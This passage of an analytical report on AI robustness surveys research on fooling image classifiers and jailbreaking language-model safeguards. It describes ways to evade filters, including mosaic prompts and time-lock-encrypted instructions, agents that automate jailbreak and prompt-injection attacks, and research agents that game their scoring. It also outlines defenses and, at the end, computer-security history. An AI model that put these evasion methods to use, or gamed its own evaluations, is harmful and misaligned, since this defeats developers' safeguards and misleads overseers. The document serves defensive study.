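The amount of extra data depends heavily on the task. Schmidt and colleagues also studied points whose coordinates are all either −1 or 1, much like the nearly black-and-white pixels of handwritten digits. A linear classifier needs far more data to be robust here too. But if it first rounds each coordinate to −1 or 1, it erases any small change the attacker has made and no longer needs the extra data.

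### Does accuracy conflict with robustness?

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task in which every highly accurate classifier is fragile, no matter how much data it is trained on. Each input has one strong clue, which points to the correct class 95% of the time, and many very weak clues.

Suppose a classifier averages 10,000 weak clues. Each clue is an independent random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other. One clue is almost useless alone, but the average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign gives the right class 99.9% of the time. An attacker can reduce accuracy to 0.1% by shifting every clue 0.06 toward the wrong class, a tiny change compared with each clue's normal variation.

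A classifier that ignores the weak clues is 95% accurate with or without an attack. To do better on ordinary inputs, it has to use the weak clues, which makes it vulnerable to attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, in this task, any classifier with an error rate of δ on ordinary inputs has an accuracy of at most 19δ under attack. A classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can therefore be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate can be at most 76% accurate.

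This theorem is about an invented task, and nobody has proved that photographs behave the same way. Tsipras and colleagues did measure a trade-off in real networks. Adversarial training improved clean accuracy on handwritten digits when there were few training images, but reduced it with the full training set. But clean and robust accuracy have risen together in the CIFAR-10 record, so current models haven't reached a point where neither can improve without reducing the other.

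### Predictive but fragile features

If photographs also contain many weak clues, ordinary training rewards a model for using them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested this directly in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They call any pattern that helps predict the label a useful feature. A useful feature is "non-robust" if a permitted alteration can make it point to the wrong label.

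"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that an ordinary network misclassified it. The paper then changed each label to match the network's mistake, so a dog that the network called a cat was labeled "cat". To a person, the altered images look like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. The paper trained a new network on them and tested it on normal images with correct labels.

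The adversarial alterations must contain patterns that also help to classify normal photographs, because the new network should have learned nothing useful from meaningless noise. When the researchers chose the wrong classes at random, the network classified 63.3% of the normal test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. When they always replaced a given class with the same wrong one, it still classified 43.7% correctly, even though everything a person can see in the training images pointed to the wrong answer.

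They also did the reverse, building a training set that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on this set produced a network with fairly good robust accuracy. Fragile features could also explain why an image altered to fool one network often fools another, since both have probably learned the same features.

Measurements show that useful but fragile features exist, but Ilyas and colleagues don't claim that these features explain every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes examples that exploit such features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots specific to one set of weights. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many fragile features are entangled with robust ones, which would make them harder to remove without affecting the robust ones. In *Adversarial Examples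 in Machine Learning* (2018), an annotated reading list updated in 2025, the statistician Cosma Shalizi accepts that fragile features help with normal images but is less convinced that the networks limited to robust features would withstand new attacks.

### Why robust networks may need to be large

Size could be another obstacle. A network is harder to fool if its output changes only slowly as the image changes. Mathematicians measure this with the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in output per unit of change in input. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered a network with p parameters that closely fits n training examples, each made of d numbers. Leaving out logarithmic factors and terms for noise in the labels, they proved that

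$$\text{Lipschitz constant} \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

About n parameters are usually enough to fit n training examples, but a smooth fit needs about n × d, where d is the input dimension. Taken at face value, this implies that a smooth fit to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images needs roughly 150 million parameters instead of 50,000.

The proof assumes that the labels contain random noise and that the network fits the training data more closely than this noise should allow. It also assumes "isoperimetry", meaning that any smooth function of the inputs stays close to its average on nearly all of them. Later papers relax some of these conditions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves versions without isoperimetry, and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers networks with several outputs and training examples that aren't independent. *Does Order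 Matter* (2026) cites a version for loss functions that classifiers commonly use.

It is still a conjecture that the law applies to real photographs. Photographs vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels suggests, so Bubeck and Sellke had to guess an effective value for d. In a discussion they called "highly speculative", they estimated that a robust ImageNet network would need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with 0.1 to 1 billion in the robustly trained networks of the time.

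Even if the estimate is right, size would be necessary but not sufficient, because large networks with ordinary training have almost no robust accuracy. The requirement also applies only to networks that fit their training data very closely, and Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training earlier could avoid it.

### Why detection isn't an easy way out

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting altered images and classifying them are closely linked tasks, even though detection sounds easier because a detector may reject anything suspicious. Suppose a detector labels an original image correctly and, for every altered version within a distance ε, either rejects it or labels it correctly. Anyone could then use the detector to build a classifier that is robust up to ε/2 and has no option to reject.

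When the detector accepts an image, the new classifier uses the detector's label. When the detector rejects an image, the classifier searches within ε/2 of it for one the detector accepts, and uses that image's label. The search always succeeds, because the detector accepts the unaltered original, which lies within ε/2. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the detector's label for it must be correct.

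Researchers can use this to quickly check whether a claim about a detector is plausible. A detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 would imply a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, but the best known classifier trained without outside data had about 79%. Tramèr found that the claims for 12 of 14 published detectors implied classifiers far better than any that existed. Retests by Carlini and Wagner, and later by Tramèr and others, broke many of these detectors.

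The theorem ignores computing time, and the search could take far too long to be practical. A good detector could therefore exist even if nobody can build an equally good practical classifier. Tramèr still thinks this would be surprising, because nobody knows how to turn unlimited computation into robustness, and the evidence suggests that data is the main limit.

### What human vision suggests

In a small CIFAR-10 study by Bartoldson and colleagues, people did much better than the best network on attacked images that still fit their labels. This is good evidence that much greater robustness to small pixel changes is possible, and that the photographs themselves don't prevent it.

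Human vision doesn't prove that a classifier could be fully robust and also match the best clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues point out that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile features that people ignore. People have also faced an easier test, since nobody can compute a gradient through a human brain. A 2018 paper by Elsayed and colleagues describes altered images that also fool people when their time is limited.

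Human judgment is a less encouraging example for defending chatbots. Fraudsters regularly talk employees into breaking rules, which is more like jailbreaking a chatbot than altering a photograph to fool an image classifier.

### Limits on filters for language models

A chatbot filter can look for harmful meaning instead of measuring the distance from an original, so Tramèr's theorem doesn't apply to it. But Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that judging meaning also has limits. They start from Rice's theorem, a classic result in computer science, which implies that no procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether its behavior is acceptable. A perfect filter for malicious code is therefore impossible. They concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but antivirus companies face much the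 same difficulty in practice.

One theorem about filtering a model's output covers answers of limited length. Suppose the model can write its answer in any code the user chooses, and the filter has access only to the encoded answer, not the code. Any harmless-looking text could then be an encoded harmful answer, so a filter that must never let harmful content through would have to block everything.

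Real models don't fully meet the theorem's assumption that they can carry out any such transformation without error. For example, the tricks that beat Anthropic's older classifiers also made the model less capable. A real filter can also read both the user's request and the answer. Even an imperfect filter can be useful.

Every kind of filter also has trouble when an attacker splits a harmful project into harmless parts and requests them in separate conversations, a method Glukhov and colleagues call "mosaic prompts". The attacker has to know which parts to request and how they fit together, although the model may be able to help with that.

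*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to prove limits on filters that sit outside the model. Its main result relies on time-lock puzzles, which are messages that anyone can lock quickly but that take a set amount of computation to open. The paper shows that a model could exist that opens such puzzles and follows the instructions inside. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't open them in time, so it can't tell harmful prompts from innocent ones.

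They also prove that any model has a modified version whose answers are harmful by some definition, but which no efficient filter can distinguish from the original model's answers. This holds even if the filter uses more computation than the model.

Both results show that bad cases exist, and Ball and colleagues admit that the model in their main proof may be contrived. They defend such proofs by pointing to the 2016 attack on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform, in which a flaw that had seemed artificial cost over $60 million. Their warning applies most strongly to someone who must filter an untrusted model from the outside. A developer can look inside its own model, as Anthropic and OpenAI do with classifiers that read activations, and the theorems don't cover that case.

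### Limits on training a model to behave

Refusal training has a related weakness. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, 2023) proves, within a particular mathematical framework, that if training makes a behavior rarer without eliminating it, some prompt can still trigger it. The chance of triggering it rises with the prompt's length.

A simplified calculation shows why prompt length could matter. Suppose training has reduced the odds that the model will act as a malicious character to one in a million, and each sentence of a prompt doubles those odds because it fits that character better than the model's usual one. Twenty such sentences bring the odds to about even, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million.

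The theorem doesn't establish how hard it is to find a suitable prompt. A company can also limit the length of prompts or screen them with a separate classifier, so a weakness in the model's training doesn't necessarily make the whole service vulnerable.

### What the defender controls

Most of these proofs give the attacker as many attempts as needed and don't let the defender respond. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can do a good deal more:

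- **Hide how the system works.** This makes failed attempts less informative to an attacker, but Rando and colleagues warn that keeping researchers out has led to serious breaches in other areas of security.
- **Keep logs.** Failed attempts against a copy of a model on the attacker's own computer leave no trace, but failed attempts against a live service can reveal the attack before it succeeds.
- **Limit the number of attempts.** If an attacker can make only 100 attempts instead of 10,000, a safeguard can fail once in 10,000 attempts instead of once in a million and still hold the overall risk to 1%.
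- **Ban accounts.** This makes repeated attempts more expensive.
- **Patch flaws.** A fix protects the whole service at once, though variations on the attack may still work.
- **Choose what to deploy.** A company can leave out a risky tool or offer it only to customers it has checked. In the extreme case, Glukhov and colleagues note, a system could give only answers approved in advance, but it wouldn't be very useful.

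Limiting attempts is probably the most valuable of these, because it reduces the advantage an attacker gets from needing only one success. In the example, a hundredfold cut in attempts helps as much as making the safeguard a hundred times more reliable. But there seems to be little public evidence on how well limits and bans work in practice, and an attacker with many accounts can get around both. An attacker can also practice on an openly available model and use the real service only for the final attempts.

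A developer that publishes a model's weights loses nearly all these advantages, except that it was able to choose what to release. The same is true when a developer puts an image classifier in a product that an attacker can buy and take apart.

### Which advantages will last

The table gives a judgment on each source of the attacker's advantage. A theorem stays true, but it may matter less in practice as models and safeguards change.

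| Source of advantage | Evidence | Permanent? |
|---|---|---|
| One success is enough | Theorem, with exact numbers only for independent attempts | Yes, but limits on attempts can shrink it |
| Errors lie nearby in high dimensions | Theorem for spheres, conjecture for photographs | Unclear, but current models still have room to improve |
| Robust learning needs more data | Theorem for simple data, supported by measurements on CIFAR-10 | Partly, though more and better data can reduce it |
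| Accuracy conflicts with robustness | Theorem for an invented task, measured in some real networks | Only for tasks that depend on fragile clues |
| Models learn fragile features | Measured | No, it depends on training methods |
| Smooth networks must be large | Theorem under stated conditions, conjecture for ImageNet | Probably, but developers can build larger networks |
| Detection is nearly as hard as classification | Theorem that ignores computing time | Yes, but better classifiers would make it matter less |
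| Outside filters can miss disguised content | Theorems about worst cases | Yes for perfect filters, less so for useful ones |
| Training leaves traces of bad behavior | Theorem within one framework | Only while training suppresses behavior without removing it |

The evidence from humans suggests that most of the present weakness in image classifiers comes from current methods, but a larger part of the weakness in chatbots is probably permanent. Mosaic prompts, which split a harmful project into harmless parts, will probably keep working to some degree, because a model that refused every such part would be of little use. They work best for people who already have much of the expertise, which offers some protection against novices. That protection will weaken if models become able to plan the whole project and the safeguards don't recognize the plan.

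## Does automation help attackers or defenders more?

Nobody seems to have run a fair test of this question, but the partial evidence leans towards attackers. AI agents have improved on the best published attacks, and language models that learn from failed attempts get past defenses that block almost all first attempts. Automated defense is cheap and works well against known kinds of attack, but there is less evidence that it works against new ones. The balance is less clear for a company that runs its own model, because most experiments leave out such a company's main advantages.

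### What a fair test would measure

Automation will almost certainly make both attack and defense cheaper, so it isn't enough to show that AI can do one of them. The question is whether there is differential acceleration, meaning that automation speeds up one more than the other. A fair test would need four things:

- **Equal models and computing budgets.** Otherwise the result mostly reflects which side had the better model.
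- **An adaptive attacker.** The attacker should see how the finished defense responds and change its approach.
- **A cap on false refusals.** A defender could otherwise win by blocking everything.
- **A result stated as a cost.** A success rate alone can mislead. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*, a podcast interview, Carlini points out that 70% robust accuracy just means an attacker should try about four times.

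Suppose an attacker must spend A₀ to reach a fixed goal, such as one universal jailbreak. The developer then spends D on defense, which raises the attacker's cost to A₁. Each dollar of defense has added

$$r = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{D}$$

dollars to the cost of an attack.

To detect differential acceleration, researchers would have to measure r twice, once with people doing the work on both sides and once with AI. A single measurement with AI on both sides would show who is ahead now, but not whether automation changed the balance. Suppose a human team spends $100,000 and raises the cost of a jailbreak from $1,000 to $11,000, so r is 0.10. With AI on both sides, the same defense costs $10,000 and raises the cost of a jailbreak from $50 to $550, so r is 0.05. Defense has become ten times cheaper and attack twenty times cheaper, so automation has helped the attacker more.

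The absolute costs matter as well as the ratio, because far more people can afford a $550 attack than an $11,000 one. If r had stayed at 0.10, a developer with its old budget could still have added about $10,000 to the cost of an attack, as long as extra spending remained equally effective.

### Breaking published image defenses

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti et al., 2025) tests whether language-model agents can break published image defenses on their own. An earlier draft (Carlini, Rando et al., 2025) describes 51 defenses in their original research code and 24 that experts had rewritten as student exercises. An agent breaks a defense if its attack cuts the defended model's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on unaltered images.

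| Attacker | Student exercises broken | Real defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

In the draft, each attempt to break a defense cost between $0.51 and $3.74 in model fees, depending on the model, and took about 20 to 45 minutes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest fees, which came to roughly $4 for each real defense it broke. Carlini says in the interview that he broke a defense from a leading security conference in "an hour or 2", though he considered it an unusually easy one. An expert with his experience would cost far more than $4 but would also succeed much more often.

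Many of the agents' failures had little to do with security. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses that relied on an outdated software library, because the agents kept calling functions that the old version didn't have. Models have become much better at programming since mid-2025, so these results probably understate what current agents can do. Some of the defenses already had published attacks, which the models might have seen in training, but giving an agent the relevant attack paper didn't help much.

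### Finding new attacks on language models

In *Claudini* (2026), agents wrote new attack programs by starting with 33 published methods and testing their own variations under a fixed computing budget, mostly without human direction. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open safeguard model from OpenAI. The best published method got past it on 48% of 40 harmful requests, and the agents' best method on 80%. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model specially trained to resist prompt injection, the best published method succeeded in 82% of 50 test cases even after careful tuning, while the agents' best method succeeded in all 50. The agents had developed that attack using only other models.

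The 80% figure is probably a little too high, because it is the best result from a run of 100 versions. But a separate run reached 75%, so luck is unlikely to explain most of the gain. The agents rarely invented new methods; they mostly combined and tuned existing ones, and did much worse without the library of earlier attacks. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, and because its weights are public, no company can ban an attacker from using it.

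These attacks need the target's weights, so they don't directly threaten a chatbot that a company keeps on its own servers. For those systems, the most worrying result is in the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, which reports an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks of the best-defended systems. Gray-market attackers may not have the institute's skill or access, but the result shows that automated search can succeed even against strong layered safeguards.

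### Automating the defense

Developers already automate much of their defensive work. Anthropic trains its safeguard classifiers largely on examples that other models wrote, and OpenAI's automated search found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol that the company then used to test its safeguards. Panfilov and colleagues note in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends* that human red-teaming is expensive and hard to scale, and that people often miss strange-looking inputs that programs find.

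A defense that never changes is at a disadvantage against an attacker who learns from every failure. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) tested existing jailbreak defenses against two adaptive attacks. One defense that had reduced a fixed attack's success to near zero failed in about a third of episodes when the attacker could adapt. Several research groups have therefore tried to make defenses learn as well.

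Researchers can train an attacker model and a defender model together. The attacker rewrites harmful requests, the defender answers them, and each improves in response to the other. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) compares this with training only one side. A defender trained alone against fixed attacks soon became almost perfect at resisting them but did poorly on unfamiliar tests. The jointly trained defender improved more slowly but ended up substantially more robust. When only the attacker was trained, many of its rewritten requests no longer asked for the same thing as the originals.

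The same experiments show why a fair test needs a cap on false refusals. After joint training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model complied with only 53% of harmless requests. When the model could reason privately before answering, it complied with 94% and remained safe. The version without private reasoning would have looked like a good defense if judged only by attack success rate.

*CoDeL* (2026) applies joint training to prompt injection. Its defender was tested on two sets of attacks that it hadn't seen in training and that adapt to the defense under test. The attacks succeeded 8.1% and 12.4% of the time, compared with 18.9% and 17.5% against Meta-SecAlign, the next-best defense. This is encouraging, but both sets of attacks use AgentDojo, the collection of simulated tasks on which the defender had trained.

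Meta-SecAlign's record is a reason for caution. One adaptive attacker succeeded against it only 18.9% of the time, but the agents in *Claudini* reached 100% against the 70-billion-parameter version. The tests differ in important ways, since the agents had the model's weights and only needed it to print one chosen word. Still, a low success rate for one adaptive attacker is clearly not much of a guarantee against another, and CoDeL's defender hasn't been tested against agents like those in *Claudini*.

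Other projects leave the model unchanged and automate the design of the software around it, which controls what an agent reads and does. In *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026), a program repeatedly revised this software in response to failures. The resulting defenses were better than handwritten ones and kept much of their advantage under two adaptive attacks. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) describes a similar search that requires the agent to remain useful and uses each confirmed attack to guide the defense's design.

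### Automated research on defenses

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) conducted the broadest study of automated defensive research, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They used Claude Opus 4.8 agents to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behavior in small open models, including jailbreaks, prompt injection, deception, flattery and social bias.

For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and shared their results. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU, and a separate program scored the trained model on several public tests. The agents couldn't see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model, so most of their methods used training data that the target model had written. Another test that the agents didn't know about checked whether the improvement carried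 over to new material.

The best-scoring method beat the untrained model on this hidden test for all ten problems. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. But the result of training against only one public test didn't generalize.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. Running five agents for that long cost about $130 at $4 an hour each, not counting the GPUs, while one researcher cost $1,200 for eight hours at $150 an hour. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' best method was the best of roughly 150.

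This is good evidence that automation can make defensive research much cheaper, but it's weak evidence about whether automation helps defenders more than attackers. The jailbreak tests used fixed collections of harmful requests and known attacks. Another model also audited the finished defenses with jailbreaks it invented, in conversations of up to five turns. But unlike the attackers in the retests by Nasr and colleagues, it didn't make hundreds of attempts to find a particular defense's weaknesses.

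The defenses may also have made the models less useful. Scores on a test of following instructions fell for all ten problems, and by 9.5 to 12 points for jailbreaks and prompt injection. The check on general ability missed this because it had so few test questions that it could detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. The check also didn't directly limit false refusals in these experiments.

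A later experiment was closer to what a developer would do. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 on all ten problems at once, and rejected changes that increased false refusals. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Since the audit combined all ten problems, the score doesn't measure how well the model would resist a determined jailbreaker.

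### Are attacks easier to automate because they are easier to check?

An agent can improve quickly at a task if it can tell when it has succeeded. Carlini and colleagues chose to study attacks on image defenses partly because anyone can verify an attack by running the classifier on the altered images. An attacking agent can try thousands of ideas and keep whatever works. A defender can't check its work in the same way, since a defense that has survived every attack so far may fail against the next one.

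Statistical testing gives the defender only limited assurance. If n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, or about 0.03% after 10,000 failures. But this bound applies only to attacks from the same source as the ones tested. It doesn't cover attackers who find a better method, and automated research is meant to find better methods.

Agents that do research sometimes cheat, and this also causes more trouble for defenders than for attackers. In *Claudini*, one agent ran out of real improvements and began exploiting the scoring, for example by searching for lucky starting points. Its score improved, but the attack didn't work any better on new targets. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 proposed defenses, most often an agent resubmitting the same method to get a luckier score. Testing on a few new targets is enough to expose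 a fake attack, but if a defense only appears to work, its flaws may go unnoticed until someone breaks it.

The argument is weaker for the most dangerous misuse. An attacker can easily tell whether a prompt injection made an agent send an email. Someone who asks for instructions for a biological weapon may have no safe way to check whether the answer is correct, and an automated attacker working for that person would have the same problem. Defenders also don't need to prove that a system is perfectly secure if they only aim to make jailbreaks slow and expensive.

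A better automated attack is also a better test for the defender. *Claudini* argues that nobody should believe a new defense works unless it survives this kind of search. If developers adopted that standard, automated attacks would help them discard bad defenses before release, though not show them how to build good ones.

### What defenders gain from each attack

Defenders can use every attack they find as training data, which is how adversarial training works. How much this helps depends on how many kinds of attack there are. Suppose there are 100 equally common kinds of jailbreak, and blocking one has no effect on the others. After the developer has blocked 90, an attacker needs ten times as many tries to find one that works. If there were a million kinds, blocking 90 would barely increase the number of tries needed.

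The evidence is mixed on which case is closer to reality. FAR.AI searched with known techniques and found no universal jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that developers can block most of the familiar kinds. But the UK AI Security Institute expected to find more jailbreaks like the ones OpenAI had just fixed. The joint-training results suggest that a defender learns more from a changing set of attacks than from a fixed one, so automation should at least help developers block whole families of attack instead of single prompts.

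A developer also pays for a defense once and protects every user with it. Suppose it spends $1 million and raises the cost of finding a jailbreak from $300 to $15,000. If 1,000 attackers each have to find their own, their combined costs rise by $14.7 million. If one finds a jailbreak and shares it with the rest, their combined costs rise by only $14,700. But a widely shared jailbreak is easier for the developer to notice and block, so attackers have to choose between keeping it secret and sharing the cost. They don't face this choice with an open model, because the developer can't block anything after release.

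The developer can also search for weaknesses before release, with full access to the model and possibly a stronger model to search with than anyone outside has. This advantage shrinks after release as attackers get better models, so automated testing helps most if the developer keeps running it.

### How close has anyone come to a fair test?

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, probably came closest to answering this question. They had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro play both attacker and defender in every combination, in 945 contests. The 21 tasks included sorting support tickets and judging research papers, and the attacker tried to make the defender reveal a secret or reach the wrong decision. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could learn from the defender's earlier answers, while the defender started each round with no memory of earlier rounds.

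In the first round, attackers never succeeded against Opus or GPT-5.4 and succeeded in 1% of contests against Gemini. By the fifteenth, they had succeeded in 7.9% against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini, and the rates were still rising. The attackers improved because they learned from earlier attempts. In a follow-up on three tasks, an attacker that remembered its earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, and one without that memory won none.

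Simple defenses also helped. In another follow-up, the attack success rate fell from 57% to 31% when the defender could remember earlier rounds. In a third, it fell from 41% to 26% when one extra paragraph of instructions told the defender to trust the original task over later additions that contradicted it. This instruction stopped every attack that relied on a false claim of authority in two of the tasks, but it did nothing to protect a password in another. It might also make a model ignore legitimate corrections, so its full downside is unclear.

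The contests meet two of the four conditions, since both sides used the same models and the attackers were adaptive. But the main experiment had no cap on false refusals, and Jain and colleagues didn't record what either side spent. The defenders also did no research and only answered each request, while the attackers worked on the problem for 15 rounds.

In a related competition where both sides could prepare, human teams wrote 21 attack programs and 20 defense programs, all for the same open model. The choice of defense program changed the attack success rate by up to 26.5 percentage points and the choice of attack program by up to 23.3, so neither side's engineering clearly mattered more. The defenses didn't seem to depend on refusing everything. The median team gave helpful answers on 96.6% of harmless topics at the first attempt, although those topics came from separate practice tasks.

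Howe and colleagues measured cost on both sides and found a result that favored attackers, but both sides ran fixed programs instead of having AI invent new methods. No study seems to combine a cost measurement like theirs with capable agents on both sides and a cap on false refusals. None of the studies repeats the contest with human researchers, which would be necessary to show that automation speeds up one side more than the other.

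On current evidence, automation probably favors the attacker when the target is an open model or when attempts are unlimited. Agents have already outperformed the best published attacks in these settings, and an automated attacker can keep searching after the defense has stopped changing. Attackers and defenders are more evenly matched when the target is a well-run commercial service, because the company can limit attempts and keep updating its safeguards. Some experts have become more hopeful about defending such services. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* describes FAR.AI's Adam Gleave, who has worked on robustness for a decade, as "until recently fairly bearish" about building effective defenses.

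Large developers are in the best position to test fairly whether automation helps attackers or defenders more. They could record how much they spend on automated red-teaming and how much longer outside experts then need to find a jailbreak, while holding the rate of false refusals fixed. Publishing those figures for two or three successive models would be more informative than publishing another attack success rate.

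## What does the history of computer security suggest?

The history of computer security suggests that developers can contain prompt injection if they accept less useful agents, but that they are unlikely to fix jailbreaks completely any time soon. Defenders have almost eliminated some kinds of attack, usually decades after the flaw became known. They succeeded when they could define the flaw exactly and remove every instance of it at once, and nobody can yet do either for jailbreaks.

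The table lists four older problems as a reference class, a set of past cases for estimating how a new one will go. The dates are approximate because remedies spread gradually.

| Problem | Flaw known | Effective remedy | Wide use | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflows | By 1972 | Safer languages by then, compiler defenses in 1998 | Compiler defenses by 2008, safer languages still spreading | Older code in unsafe languages |
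| SQL injection | 1990s | 1990s | After about 2010 | Occasional serious breaches |
| Spam | 1990s | None, but good filters from the early 2000s | 2000s | A steady trickle of spam |
| Ciphers with short keys | 1977 | By 2001 | 2000s | Stolen keys and faulty software |

### Buffer overflows

A buffer is a block of memory that a program sets aside for data. Suppose a program reserves eight bytes for a user's name and uses the ninth to record whether the user is an administrator. If the program doesn't check the length of the name, a nine-letter name overwrites that record. In the worst cases, an attacker can make the computer run the input as if it were part of the program.

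The Shostack + Friends Blog post *Buffer Overflows and History* (2008) notes that people understood buffer overflows by 1972, when James P. Anderson described them in a planning study on computer security. In 1988, the Morris worm used one to spread across the early internet. The hacker magazine Phrack published a step-by-step explanation of the technique in 1996, and in 1998 researchers presented StackGuard, a compiler add-on that stops a program when it detects certain overflows. The post credits open discussion of the technique for such defenses, which it describes as widespread by October 2008.

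These defenses make overflows harder to exploit but leave the bugs in place, and careful programming doesn't reliably prevent them. *Buffer Overflows* (2015), a summary of a paper by Crispin Cowan and colleagues, cites a small printing utility that still had an overflow after a security audit.

Better remedies existed long before people used them widely. COBOL, a programming language from around 1960, prevents most overflows. According to *Buffer Overflows*, many older computers also blocked anything stored in a data area from running, but later designers gave up this protection to make computers faster. Programmers then wrote a great deal of system software in C and C++, which don't automatically check whether data fits.

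Rust, a newer language, offers similar control over the computer and checks how a program uses memory. Google has used it for much of its new Android code. Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities, which include buffer overflows, fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that they fell below 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025.

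Vander Stoep puts the historical rate for C and C++ at about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines of code. Android's five million lines of Rust had produced one, a rate of 0.2 per million, and Google fixed it before release. A single case is a tiny sample, but even the top of a 95% confidence interval would be about 1.1 per million, roughly 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++. The comparison probably overstates Rust's advantage somewhat, because people have had less time to find flaws in newer code.

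More than 50 years after the 1972 study, the flaw hasn't disappeared. Google expects C and C++ to remain in use, and about 4% of Android's Rust code is in blocks where programmers can bypass some of the language's checks.

### SQL injection

Programs send requests to databases in a language called SQL. A carelessly written website builds a request by pasting a visitor's input into prewritten SQL. If the input also contains SQL, the database can't distinguish it from the programmer's code, so it may carry out the visitor's commands.

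A parameterized query prevents this by sending the request and the input separately. The request contains blanks, and the database interprets the request before filling them in, so it treats whatever the visitor types only as data.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C writes that SQL injection attacks were first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010. By then many websites depended on SQL, and few had protected themselves. A decade of leaks led to better defaults, and he says the flaw is now rare in websites, but it can still do great damage. In 2023 criminals used an SQL injection flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, to steal data from many organizations.

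Database software already offered parameterized queries in the 1990s, so programmers took more than ten years to adopt an easy and almost completely effective fix for SQL injection.

### Spam and encryption

Spam has no exact definition, because people disagree about which messages are junk. Since the early 2000s, mail providers have relied heavily on filters that learn from messages users mark as junk. Spammers change their wording and the filters learn again. Neither side has won in over twenty years, but email is still usable.

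Imperfect spam filters can still work because spammers need volume. Suppose a spammer spends $10 to send a million messages, which would bring in $100 if they all arrived. A filter that stops 95% of them cuts the income to $5, so the campaign loses money. An attacker who needs only one success could expect to get past the same filter in about 20 tries.

Encryption is the clearest win for defenders. The United States adopted a standard cipher with a 56-bit key in 1977, and critics immediately said the key was too short. In 1998 a purpose-built machine found a key in less than three days. The replacement standard, adopted in 2001, uses keys of at least 128 bits, and nobody has published a practical way to break the cipher itself.

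Each extra bit in an encryption key doubles the number of keys an attacker must try but adds very little work for the user. A machine that could try every 56-bit key in one second would need about 150 trillion years to try every 128-bit key. In the adversarial-training experiments by Howe and colleagues, by contrast, the compute needed for an attack grew more slowly than the compute used for defense.

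Encryption still depends on keeping the key secret, so attackers now mostly steal keys, exploit faulty software or trick people into giving them access.

### What the successes had in common

Programmers can define a buffer overflow exactly, as a write outside the memory reserved for the data. A computer can check for this without knowing who the attacker is or what they want. SQL injection is also easy to define, as input that changes the structure of a query. Cryptographers can specify what an attacker sees and what counts as breaking the cipher.

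An exact definition made it possible to remove a whole class of flaws instead of fixing them one at a time, which can be hopelessly slow. Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), imagines a large program with a million bugs, each of which turns up on average once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug a year. A defender with 10 million hours finds about 10,000 in the first year, which is only 1% of the total, so there is a 99% chance that the attacker's bug isn't among them. (Anderson gives the defender's share as 10%, which seems to be an arithmetic slip and doesn't affect his argument.)

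At that rate, the defender would need about 69 years to find half the bugs. But Anderson notes that if half of them are overflows of one kind, a new compiler might remove them all at once. The attacker would still have the other half, so defenders have to keep finding remedies for other classes. Most of Android's remaining vulnerabilities are now of other kinds.

### Who had a reason to pay

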